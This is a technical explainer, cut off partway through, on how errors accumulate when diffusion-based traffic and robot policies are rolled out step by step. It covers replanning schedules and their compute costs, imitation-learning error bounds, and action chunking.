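# Error accumulation in step-by-step rollouts of generative models, and how often to replan

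## How a generative model is run step by step

A generative traffic model is a neural network, trained on recordings of real driving, that produces new motion for the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene. Engineers use these models to simulate traffic when they test self-driving software. The model predicts where every road user will be a moment later, the simulator moves them there, and the new positions become the input for the next prediction. A run of this loop is called a rollout. Generative models that control robots run in a similar loop, but with arm movements instead of car positions.

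A simpler way to fill a simulator with traffic is to replay the recording. This works until the car under test does something the recorded car did not. A replayed car keeps to its old path even if another car has stopped across it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which set up a public competition for simulated road users, points out that replay therefore makes other drivers look much more aggressive than they are. It adds that simple rule-based drivers have the opposite fault and accommodate everybody. A learned model should be less aggressive than replayed cars and less accommodating than rule-based ones.

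In an example busy junction with that competition's settings, the model receives the map, the traffic lights and 1.1 seconds of every road user's past movement. It then moves every road user for 8 seconds at 10 steps a second, so T = 80 steps. A scene holds up to 128 road users, including the autonomous vehicle, and entrants must supply 32 different rollouts of each scene.

### A policy that samples

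A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network fitted to examples, which at the junction are examples of human driving. Many traffic models output a car's next position rather than pedal and steering commands. Montali and colleagues call these models policies too, since one can count the next position as the action.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of building a policy. A regression policy returns a single action for each observation, and training minimises the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. A generative policy represents a distribution of actions given the observation, and to run it, one draws a sample from that distribution.

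Sampling is useful at the junction because drivers there make different choices. Suppose that half the recorded drivers in one lane turned left and half went straight on. The average of the two paths minimises the squared error, but it leads to the kerb between the exits, where nobody drove. A generative policy turns left in about half its rollouts and goes straight on in the others. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a robot has to push a T-shaped block and can reach around it from either side.

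In a simulator, a spread of outcomes is also valuable in itself. Montali and colleagues scored entries by how probable the recorded future was under the 32 submitted rollouts. One motion-prediction model, replanning at every step, scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.421 when it sampled different ones.

In robotics, Pan and colleagues compared generative and regression policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Regression did about as well except on a few tasks that need high precision. On the block-pushing task, replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered the success rate only from 0.97 to 0.95. Evidence about diversity does not transfer easily between robotics and traffic simulation, because a traffic simulator has to reproduce the range of things that drivers do, while a robot needs only one action that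 works.

### From noise to a plan

Most of the generative policies at issue are diffusion models. Their training starts by spoiling good data. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SceneDiffuser*, a traffic model from the self-driving company Waymo, store a scene as a block of numbers x, with one entry for each road user, time step and feature (position, heading, size, type). They then mix in random noise ε:

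z = αx + σε, with α = cos(πt/2) and σ = sin(πt/2).

The noise level t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the scene is intact, at t = 0.5 scene and noise have equal weight, and at t = 1 only noise remains. The network receives the noisy scene z, the noise level t, the map, the traffic lights and the known past, and learns to predict v = αε − σx. If v is correct, the clean scene is exactly x = αz − σv.

Sampling runs the other way, starting with the whole block filled with pure noise. The network makes a first, poor estimate of the clean scene, and the sampler replaces the past part of that estimate with what really happened, so that the future has to connect to it. The sampler then adds noise again, slightly less than before, and the network makes a better estimate. Each pass is called a denoising step. After N steps, the noise is gone and the block holds a plan with a future path for everyone at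 the junction, all generated jointly. Starting from different noise gives a different plan. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as refinement from coarse to fine and names slowness as its drawback. Flow models, which are closely related, learn a velocity field that carries noise to data along a smooth path, and they also need several runs of the network per sample.

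The user can choose N at run time. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising steps and sampled with 10, which took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. Jiang and colleagues use N = 16.

The number of network runs, called function evaluations, is a slightly rough measure of computation that does not depend on the hardware. The part of the network that processes the map or camera images need not run again at every denoising step. Chi and colleagues run theirs once per plan, and *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving planner that stores the result in the same way. Some samplers also run the network twice per denoising step, and for those N should count the runs. Still, time follows the count fairly closely. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*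 (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) reports 91 milliseconds per plan with 5 denoising steps and 411 with 25, so five times the steps took about four and a half times as long.

### Plan length, execution interval and the loop

The plan length F is the number of future steps the model predicts each time the simulator queries it. The execution interval k is the number of those steps the simulator carries out before querying the model again, and it can be anything from 1 to F.

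Papers use different letters for the plan length and the execution interval. Chi and colleagues write T_p and T_a. Robotics papers often call a short plan an action chunk, and *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) uses H for the length of the chunk and N for the number of actions that the robot executes. The values vary even more. Phoolari and colleagues sample 8 seconds of motion, execute a tenth of a second and replan, so they discard 79 of every 80 predicted steps. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SceneDiffuser for trips across a city, runs for 600 steps with k = 40 in its main experiments, or 15 plans a minute.

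A run is open loop if nothing that happens during it can change what the model has predicted. It is closed loop if the model receives the current state of the scene at each step and can respond to it. Montali and colleagues give a short algorithm for each. In the open-loop algorithm, every road user's path for steps 1 to 80 depends only on what happened before step 1. In the closed-loop algorithm, each road user's position at step t depends on everything before t, including what the autonomous vehicle did a tenth of a second earlier. Their competition accepts only closed-loop entries.

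It also requires a separation between the driving system and the traffic around it. The probability of the next scene must split into two factors:

q(next scene | past) = π(vehicle under test | past) × q(everyone else | past).

The split lets a tester remove one driving system and plug in another. A single model that plans the autonomous vehicle and the surrounding cars together can fail this condition even if it feeds its outputs back at every step, because all the cars follow a shared plan that an outside driving system would not have. Tan and colleagues therefore run two models, and neither receives the other's moves until the simulator has carried them out.

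In practice, the loop is only partly closed. With k = 40 at 10 steps a second, the cars run open loop for four seconds at a time. Papers also use "closed loop" loosely. Researchers have tested nearly all diffusion planners in traffic that is either replayed from a recording or controlled by a benchmark's ready-made reactive agents. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* calls these settings "pseudo-closed-loop".

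### Three schedules and what they cost

One-shot generation samples a single plan that covers the whole run (F = T) and plays it back. At the junction, the model samples all 8 seconds for all the cars before the first car moves. This requires one sample, or N function evaluations.

Full replanning carries out k steps, discards the rest of the plan and samples a new one from pure noise, starting from the cars' current positions. The run needs ⌈T/k⌉ plans of N evaluations each, or N × ⌈T/k⌉ evaluations in total. Because the new plan doesn't reuse any of the old one, a car that was going to turn left may be going straight a tenth of a second later, which is one way errors build up.

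Amortised reuse also starts with one full sample. The simulator then keeps the plan, shifts it forward as time passes and refines it with about one denoising step per simulated step, leaving the distant future noisier than the near future. This takes N evaluations for the first plan and one for each of the T simulated steps, or about N + T in all.

With the junction's T = 80 and the N = 16 of Jiang and colleagues, the formulas give:

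| Schedule | Formula | Function evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot generation | N | 16 |
| Full replanning, k = 1 | N × T/k | 1,280 |
| Full replanning, k = 10 | N × T/k | 128 |
| Amortised reuse | N + T | 96 |

Jiang and colleagues describe amortised reuse as needing one-sixteenth as many evaluations as full replanning at every step. That ratio is per simulated step, and including the first plan reduces the saving to a little over 13 times. Full replanning uses the same 96 evaluations as amortised reuse at k = 14, when the cars go 1.4 seconds without new information.

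These numbers are small for one rollout but add up over a benchmark. The competition's test set has 44,920 scenes, and 32 rollouts of each would take about 1.8 billion evaluations with full replanning at every step, or 138 million with amortised reuse. Each evaluation moves all the cars at once, and a computer can run many rollouts in parallel, but the denoising steps within a rollout must run in sequence. Jiang and colleagues report that the developers of Versatile Behavior Diffusion, another diffusion simulator, found it infeasible to replan even once a second over the whole test set and ran only 500 selected scenes in closed loop.

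One-shot generation appears to need the least computation of the three methods, and its trajectories scored as the most realistic in Jiang and colleagues' own comparison. They still rule it out for simulation, because the simulated cars can't react to the driving system under test. Suppose the plan has the tested system's car clearing a junction, but two seconds into the run the system brakes for a cyclist. The car behind already has its 80 positions, so it drives into the stopped vehicle. The tester learns nothing about the driving system from this crash, because any human driver in the car behind would have braked. One-shot generation remains useful where no outside driver takes part, as in forecasting.

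Every schedule therefore trades off accuracy over time, reactivity and compute. Accuracy over time is how well the simulated traffic keeps resembling real traffic as the run goes on. Reactivity is how quickly and correctly the simulated cars respond to events the plan did not cover. Compute is the number of function evaluations.

Liu, Niedoba and colleagues (2025) measured all three in *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation*. To measure accuracy, they generated 3 seconds of traffic and took the average distance from the recorded positions, using the best of six joint samples. To measure reactivity, they made one car per scene follow its recorded path at a falling speed, so that it covered only half the distance in 4 seconds, and counted how often the other cars hit it. They tested their version of amortised reuse, rolling diffusion, with a shorter and a longer window.

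| Schedule | Distance from recording (m) | Collision rate with the slowed car | Prediction time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot generation | 0.388 | 0.052 | 0.07 |
| Full replanning, F = 10, k = 1 | 0.692 | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| Rolling diffusion, shorter window | 0.673 | 0.019 | 0.34 |
| Rolling diffusion, longer window | 0.654 | 0.024 | 0.20 |

One-shot generation was the most accurate and the fastest, but its cars hit the slowed car nearly four times as often as cars that replanned at every step. Rolling diffusion was slightly less reactive than full replanning but much faster, and a longer window made it less reactive and faster still. Each collision rate is based on 1,440 scenes with three samples each, so the increase from 0.014 to 0.019 represents about 20 extra collisions, while one-shot generation had about 160 more than full replanning. The slowed car was the only kind of surprise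 tested, and it was fairly mild.

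## Why errors grow along a rollout

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, replanning at every step left the simulated cars further from the recorded traffic than generating the whole rollout at once. Part of the difference arose because each new plan started from positions the model had just generated, which were already slightly wrong. How fast such errors grow depends on how much each step enlarges or shrinks the existing error, and on how well the model predicts from scenes unlike any it was trained on.

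### What one step does to an error

Suppose a simulated car is a small distance e from where it should be. If it has drifted towards the edge of its lane, the model may steer it back, and the error shrinks. If it has drifted towards another car, both may swerve, and the error grows. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error, and let ε be the largest new error that the model can add in one step. Then

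e(t+1) ≤ L × e(t) + ε.

Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, apply this inequality to world models, which are networks that predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. If the run starts from a correct state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series gives, after T steps,

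e(T) ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply Tε when L = 1. For the 80 steps of the junction example:

| L | Largest possible error after 80 steps | If ε is 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20ε | 20 cm |
| 1 | 80ε | 80 cm |
| 1.05 | 971ε | 9.7 m |

Halving ε halves the error in every row, but lowering L from 1.05 to 0.95 reduces the error almost fiftyfold. The error also stays bounded when L is below 1. At L = 0.95, it never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 20ε, however long the run.

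These are upper bounds. A run reaches them only if every step adds the largest possible error, in the same direction as the earlier ones. With L = 1, independent errors of typical size ε and random sign would mostly cancel, leaving about 9ε after 80 steps instead of 80ε.

L is also hard to estimate. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives the same formula for models of linked objects and computes the amplification factor from the links and the network's weights. The factor was 8.7 per step for 50 objects in a chain and 225 for 50 objects all linked to each other, yet the measured error in both cases hardly changed between step 4 and step 32. Some runs with other patterns of links did diverge, including all three in which a few objects had most of the links. The computed factor for those three was only 24, so a bound computed this way is a poor guide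 to what a particular model will do.

Their more useful result is that errors in quantities that affect each other can grow even when each error would shrink on its own. Suppose two drivers at the junction each watch the other. At each step, each car's own error shrinks to 0.95 of its size, but a tenth of the other car's error is added to it. If the two errors are equal, each grows by a factor of 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 per step. If one car followed a fixed path instead, the other car's error would shrink. A model that is stable when it controls one car may therefore be unstable when it controls all of them.

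### Leaving the recorded states

The recursion requires a single ε that holds in every state the rollout reaches. Training does not provide one, because it lowers the model's error on recorded scenes, which include few examples of what drivers do when halfway across a kerb. Once the model's own mistakes have put a car there, its next prediction can be much worse than its predictions on the test set. Because of this distribution shift, ε can grow along with the error.

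In 2010 Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell proved a theorem about how much this growth in errors can harm performance in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the learner on the expert's recorded actions by ordinary supervised learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits, and each step of a run incurs a penalty between 0 and 1.

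Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert would visit. Over T such states the expected number of mistakes is Tε, so the chance that the run contains a first mistake is at most Tε. After that mistake the learner may be in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T:

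cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T²ε.

With T = 80 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, a model tested on recorded states would make an average of 0.08 mistakes per run, while the theorem allows an extra cost of up to 6.4.

Some problems come close to this. A model that must keep repeating a single bit, and whose only input is its own last output, reproduces the formula from an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite. A mistake flips the bit, and every later output is wrong until another mistake flips it back. With the same T and ε, this model produces 3.1 wrong outputs per run on average, almost forty times as many as the test predicts. The number is so high because nothing in the model's input shows that the bit is wrong, whereas a driver who has drifted out of lane usually notices.

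### Asking the expert in the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first policy trains on the expert's runs. That policy then controls the system, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. These examples are added to the dataset, a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take over some of the steps, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

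The guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To derive it, imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. If ε is now the probability of disagreement in the states that the learner itself visits, each added step costs at most uε. Adding all T of them gives

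cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + uTε.

If the expert needs three steps to correct a mistake, u = 3, and the earlier numbers give an extra cost of 0.24 instead of 6.4. Drifting within a lane is a mistake of this kind. No later action can undo a collision, so u can then be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. The two values of ε can also differ, because the learner's own states can be harder than the expert's, and it's possible that no policy of the chosen type does well in all of them.

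Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. In both games, the expert could show what to do in the situations the learner reached. Traffic recordings don't allow this, because nobody can ask the recorded drivers what they would have done a metre further to the left. A hired driver or a planning program could answer instead, but the simulated traffic would then partly copy that substitute rather than ordinary drivers.

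### When the length of the run stops mattering

The contrast between T² and T has long been the main theoretical argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than T² if it is trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action. Summed over a run, this loss equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole run, so minimising it fits the distribution of entire runs, not just the average step.

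This changes what one can prove. Suppose that there are n recorded runs and a finite set of |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run is then of order log|Π|/n, and T does not appear. If the total payoff of a run lies between 0 and R, the learner falls short of the expert by at most the order of

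R × log|Π|/n.

If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, rather than T² as in the older analysis. Ross and Bagnell's theorem remains true, but it takes the error per step as given, and in its worst case each mistake ruins a different run. Foster and colleagues instead directly bound the share of runs that contain a mistake.

This result requires the learner to use the same policy at every step, as neural networks normally do. With a separately trained policy for each step, the extra factor of T returns. Quadratic growth is also unavoidable in the worst case if R = T and the expert sometimes acts differently in the same state, although growth is linear if bad actions are easy to recover from. Human drivers do act differently in the same situation, so this less favourable result applies to traffic.

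Foster and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They varied the length of the runs and scaled the total payoff to the same range. The shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. They proved that, without further assumptions, querying the expert cannot improve on their version of behaviour cloning in the worst case. They still expect querying to help in practice, for reasons that the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture.

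### Why steering is harder than choosing a word

These results count a mistake whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's. That makes sense for a chess move or a word, but a steering angle is continuous, and a learned policy almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a smooth function learned from n exact samples. The learner can get to within about 1/n of the function, but the probability that it is exactly right at a new point is zero. The ε in T²ε is then 1, and the bound is useless. The analysis of the logarithmic loss has the same problem, since it also needs the learner to reproduce the expert's actions exactly in most runs. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can compound.

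Simchowitz and colleagues then proved that errors can grow exponentially even in exponentially stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. In the worst case, the learner's error during a run of T steps is at least of order 1.05^T times its error on the expert's states, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. For T = 80, the factor 1.05^T is about 50.

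The proof uses two systems, A and B, that the learner cannot tell apart. The experts for A and B respond identically to forward deviations and would respond in opposite ways to sideways ones, but the recordings contain only forward deviations. The learner's own small errors push it sideways, so it has to respond somehow. Let a be the strength of that response. At one setting of the construction, a learner that copies the expert's forward behaviour multiplies a sideways deviation at every step by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. For the deviation to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in A and between −0.125 and 1.875 in B, so no value works for both. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both systems, because they are stable when left alone, but it would no longer be copying the expert.

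If the system is unstable when left alone and the only training data are the expert's runs, the error can double at every step, whatever the learning algorithm or type of policy. At that rate, an error of one millionth reaches full size in 20 steps, or two seconds at the junction.

The assumptions behind the two papers differ as follows:

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues, stable systems |
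|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Whether the learner departs from the expert's action | How far the learner's action is from the expert's |
| Expert | One of the candidate policies, possibly random | Smooth, with no randomness |
| Learned policy | Any candidate, the same one at every step | Smooth, uses only the current state, with the same noise in every state |
| Data | Expert's runs only | Expert's runs only |
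| Growth with T | None, if the range of the total payoff is fixed | At least 1.05^T in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

Traffic models predict positions, so the second column fits them better, but still not well, because a diffusion model's randomness depends on the scene, the junction model sees 1.1 seconds of the past as well as the current state, and recorded drivers vary. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert corrects deviations. The error bound then grows only in proportion to T. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, and its errors did not compound. A traffic model's errors could therefore grow exponentially, but the theory doesn't show that they must.

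Simchowitz and colleagues also ran several methods on the difficult system from their proof. A network trained on squared error drifted away quickly. A diffusion policy did better, and better still when it executed 4 or 8 actions at a time. Random actions beat every learned policy because the system was stable and they did not build on earlier errors. During training, the squared-error network's loss on held-out expert data kept falling while its error in rollouts rose, so choosing the version with the lowest held-out loss would have meant choosing the one with the worst rollouts.

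### What theory says about committing to several actions

The exponential bound for stable systems applies to policies that react to the current state at every step, not to those that carry out several actions before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing actions in chunks can eliminate the compounding. If the system is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the total error over a run of any length is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data.

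A learned policy can make a deviation worse each time it reacts, while a stable system reduces the deviation between reactions. As a rough illustration, suppose that one reaction can multiply a deviation by 10, and that the system halves it at every step without a reaction. Four such steps reduce it by a factor of 16, which more than offsets the reaction. If a reaction could multiply the deviation by 100, seven steps would be enough. The number of steps needed between reactions grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, and Zhang and colleagues find little to gain from taking more.

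The theorem applies only if the policy executes the chunk it predicts, so it does not cover a schedule like that of Phoolari and colleagues, who predict 80 steps and carry out one. The system must also be stable, because in an unstable system a wrong action can cause harm before the chunk ends. Zhang and colleagues note that robot arms are usually stable when the policy outputs target positions, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each target. For unstable systems, they recommend adding noise to the expert's movements while recording some of the demonstrations, so that the data show how the expert recovers. That is possible in a robotics laboratory but not with traffic that has already been recorded. A traffic simulator places its cars exactly where the model puts them, which resembles position control, but the driving system under test is also part of the environment,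 and its developers cannot assume in advance that it will respond stably.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the worst case changes with the execution interval k. In its example, the expert moves straight ahead. The learner does too, but at every step it also moves sideways by ε plus its current distance from the expert's line. Its distance from the line is ε after one step, 3ε after two and 7ε after three. This is the recursion from the start of the section with L = 2, because the old deviation remains and the learner's reaction adds the same amount again.

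Now let the learner look only once every k steps. If it is a distance d from the line when it looks, it moves sideways by d + ε at each of the next k steps and ends up at (k + 1)d + kε. Each look therefore multiplies the old error by k + 1 instead of 2, but there are only T/k looks. The worst-case growth falls from 2^T to (k + 1)^(T/k), where Lazzati and colleagues write H for T:

| Execution interval k | T = 8 | T = 80 |
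|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 25 | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 8 | 9 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 40 | – | 1,681 |
| 80 | – | 81 |

Errors in real traffic models don't double at every step. At 10 steps a second, doubling would turn one millimetre into a thousand kilometres within three seconds, whereas the replanning cars in Liu and colleagues' work were off by an average of 0.69 metres over that time. Lazzati and colleagues also give rates for policies that output absolute positions, which are closer to many traffic models. Their error grows quadratically, on the order of T²ε when the policy observes the state at every step and T²ε/k when it does so every k steps. With T = 80 and k = 10, these are 6,400ε and 640ε, up to constant factors.

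All these figures depend on ε staying the same as k increases, which means the model must predict the last action of a chunk as accurately as the first. This is plausible for a robot arm among stationary objects, but less so for a car at a junction, where the right action four seconds later depends on what other drivers do in the meantime.

### Fewer decisions, or older observations?

Lazzati and colleagues proved the same upper bound for delayed policies as for chunks, even though delayed policies don't shorten the horizon. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what it observed k steps earlier, so it makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy. The bound in both cases is (k + 1)^(T/k). They were testing the usual explanation for the benefit of chunks, which is that they shorten the horizon, so a policy that decides once every ten steps has a tenth as many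 chances to go wrong.

Both methods act on older observations. The learner has accumulated less error early in a run, so an older observation looks more like the training data. If the model can predict the right action from it, that prediction is likely to be better than one based on the current, more distorted state. The number of decisions does not by itself explain the gain.

In the experiments, diffusion policies learned simulated tasks from human demonstrations. Libero-90 is a set of 90 robot-arm tasks, and the other four tasks come from the Robomimic benchmark. The figures are success rates in per cent. In the last column, the policy chose a random delay of 0 to 9 steps each time it acted.

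| Task | Current observation | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunks. On the Robomimic tasks it gained less than chunks did, and on Tool Hang only half as much. Random delays came close to chunks everywhere. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunks have a further advantage because a model trained on them learns to predict the same action from the current observation, the previous one and so on. Using all these predictions works like averaging over several models. Three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per method, gave the same pattern.

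Some of the improvement is unrelated to compounding error. People who demonstrate a task often pause, for instance when the gripper reaches a drawer handle. The current state doesn't show whether the pause has just begun or is nearly over, so a policy given only that state moves off with some probability at each step. On Libero-90, the policy predicted the demonstrator's action better from an observation up to 17 steps old than from the current one. With more data, the advantage of ten-action chunks over single actions shrank, from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 with 50.

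Delayed policies matched chunks at 15 to 20 steps a second, but not at 50 to 60. At those higher rates, performance improved considerably when the policy executed blocks of five actions. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people update their movements only a few times a second, so at high rates neighbouring actions are part of the same movement.

The experiments with delays show how chunks work, but they do not lead to a better replanning schedule for a traffic simulator. A car that always acts on half-second-old observations brakes half a second late. Acting on old observations did little harm in the robot tasks, because little in the scene moved unless the robot moved it.

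### The formula (1 − ε)^T

If errors at different steps are independent and a single error ruins the run, the chance that a run of T steps succeeds is (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the chance of an error at each step. With an error rate of 1% and 80 steps, that chance is 45%. This formula is a popular shortcut, but generative rollouts usually violate both conditions.

Errors tend to cluster because some scenes are much harder than others. Two sets of 80-step runs can therefore have the same average error rate of 1% per step but very different shares of flawless runs. If the model fails at every step in 1% of scenes and never fails in the rest, 99% of runs are flawless. If no run contains more than one error, 80% of runs contain one and only 20% are flawless. With only the average rate, we can place the share of flawless runs no more precisely than between 20% and 99%.

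Recovery makes an even larger difference. If at each step a car on course has a 1% chance of leaving it, and a car off course has a 20% chance of returning, a typical excursion lasts half a second. After 80 steps, about 95% of cars are on course, compared with the 45% that the formula gives for no recovery. Kääriäinen's repeated bit falls between these two cases because it recovers only through a second mistake.

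For continuous actions, it isn't clear what ε should be. Every predicted position is slightly wrong, so the error rate depends on how large an error the tester accepts.

The formula works for events that end a run, such as a collision, if the tester measures a separate rate ε(t) for each step. Each rate counts only the runs that have reached step t without a collision, and the tester multiplies the factors 1 − ε(t). The product equals the share of runs without a collision, whether or not the errors are independent. The rates must come from the model's own rollouts, because rates measured on recorded scenes don't include the effect of distribution shift.

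## When replanning more often helps and when it hurts

Control engineers expect a machine that replans more often to stay closer to its goal. But some generative traffic simulators, including SceneDiffuser, become less realistic when they sample new plans more often. Each outcome makes sense under different assumptions about the information available to a new plan.

### The case for each side

The standard method in control engineering is model predictive control, in which the controller plans some way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, measures the machine's position and plans again. Suppose a crosswind pushes a car sideways by 1 cm per step and the plan doesn't account for it. After 80 steps without replanning, the car is 80 cm off course. If the controller measures the position every 10 steps and steers back over the next 10, the car is never more than 10 cm off. Replanning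 at every step keeps it within 1 cm.

This works because the measurement comes from outside the plan and every new plan aims at the same line. A generative traffic model that moves every car in the scene has neither advantage. The simulator puts each car exactly where the plan placed it, so the new positions add no information. The model also has no line to return to. It has learned what drivers do next from a given position, so if a car is 10 cm off, the model may continue from there. Long plans also have an advantage over a string of short ones because the network generates all the steps of a plan together, so the end of a turn fits its beginning.

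In theory, the interval should make no difference in such a run. The probability of an 80-step future is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given everything before it:

p(x₁…x₈₀ | past) = p(x₁…x₁₀ | past) × p(x₁₁…x₂₀ | past, x₁…x₁₀) × …

The product of the probabilities is the same whether each part is ten steps long or one. A model that has exact probabilities and receives the whole past as input would therefore generate the same range of traffic however often it replans. For a real model, the replanning interval can matter for three reasons: something outside the model changes the scene, the model receives too little of the past, or its probabilities are wrong.

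### What a shorter interval changes

For the 80-step junction run, where the model receives 1.1 seconds of past movement, the execution interval k has these effects:

| k | Longest time without new information | Plans sampled | Plans based only on generated movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 80 | 69 |
| 10 | 1 s | 8 | 6 |
| 40 | 4 s | 2 | 1 |
| 80 | 8 s | 1 | 0 |

Control engineers replan often to use new information, which matters when another program drives one of the cars. At 15 metres a second, a simulated car with k = 10 can travel 15 metres before it responds to a braking car ahead.

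The model samples each new plan from the things a driver might plausibly do. If its input doesn't indicate which plan it sampled last time, it may switch to a different one.

The last column counts the predictions most exposed to distribution shift. With k = 1, after the first 1.1 seconds, the model's input contains no recorded movement, so the remaining 69 plans all start from positions the model produced.

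### Switching between equally plausible plans

Suppose a car is approaching a traffic island. Half the recorded drivers passed it on the left and half on the right, drifting sideways by 5 cm per step, or 4 metres in 80 steps. A single plan for the whole run goes to one side and clears the island.

Now suppose the model picks the side again at random at every step. Most of the movements to the left and right cancel out. The typical (root-mean-square) displacement after 80 steps is 5 cm × √80, or about 0.45 metres, so the car drives into the island even though no single plan contained an error. With a longer interval, the car moves k steps in one direction before the model picks again, and the typical displacement becomes 5 cm × √(80k), which is 1.4 metres for k = 10 and 2.8 metres for k = 40.

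Real models don't draw the side blindly, because their input includes the car's recent movement. A car that has been drifting left will probably go on drifting left. With replanning at every step, the typical displacement depends on how often the new plan keeps to the current side:

| Chance of keeping to the same side | Typical displacement after 80 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 m |
| 90% | 1.3 m |
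| 99% | 3.2 m |
| 99.9% | 3.9 m |

Even a 90% chance is not enough here, because with 80 draws the car still changes sides about eight times.

Recent movement gives stronger evidence for one side when there is more of it. Suppose drivers also wobble, so that the sideways movement in each step has a standard deviation of 10 cm. After one movement of 5 cm to the left, the odds in favour of the left-hand plan are only e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. After ten such movements, they are e^5, or about 148 to 1, a probability of 99.3%. Switching is therefore most likely just after a choice appears, and a model that receives a full second of past movement should soon settle on a side.

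Frequent replanning can hurt when recent movement carries little information about which plan the model chose earlier. Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same moment, and each goes first in half the recordings. Every joint plan is sensible, since one car goes and the other yields. But if the model draws a new plan at each step, each car moves forward in about half the steps, and both creep into the middle together. Until then their speeds are similar, so their past movement does little to make one order more likely than the other in the next plan.

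### An experiment without random redraws

Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, measured how the replanning interval affects a model that outputs a fixed number of candidate paths instead of sampling at random. Each path, called a mode, covers one car's next six seconds and has a probability. In the test, the car follows a single mode for one interval, the model predicts again from the car's new position, and the car continues with the same mode. They repeat the test separately for every mode, and all other vehicles replay their recorded movements.

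The study compared two kinds of training. In ordinary training, the model predicts only from recorded starting positions. In the other kind, the model predicts from a recorded position, the simulator carries out two seconds of the predicted path closest to the recorded one, and the model predicts again from there. It does this twice in each six-second run. Each new prediction is scored against the path the recorded driver took, so the model learns to steer back to it. This supplies the corrective examples that DAgger gets from an expert, assuming that a driver who had strayed would try to rejoin the original path.

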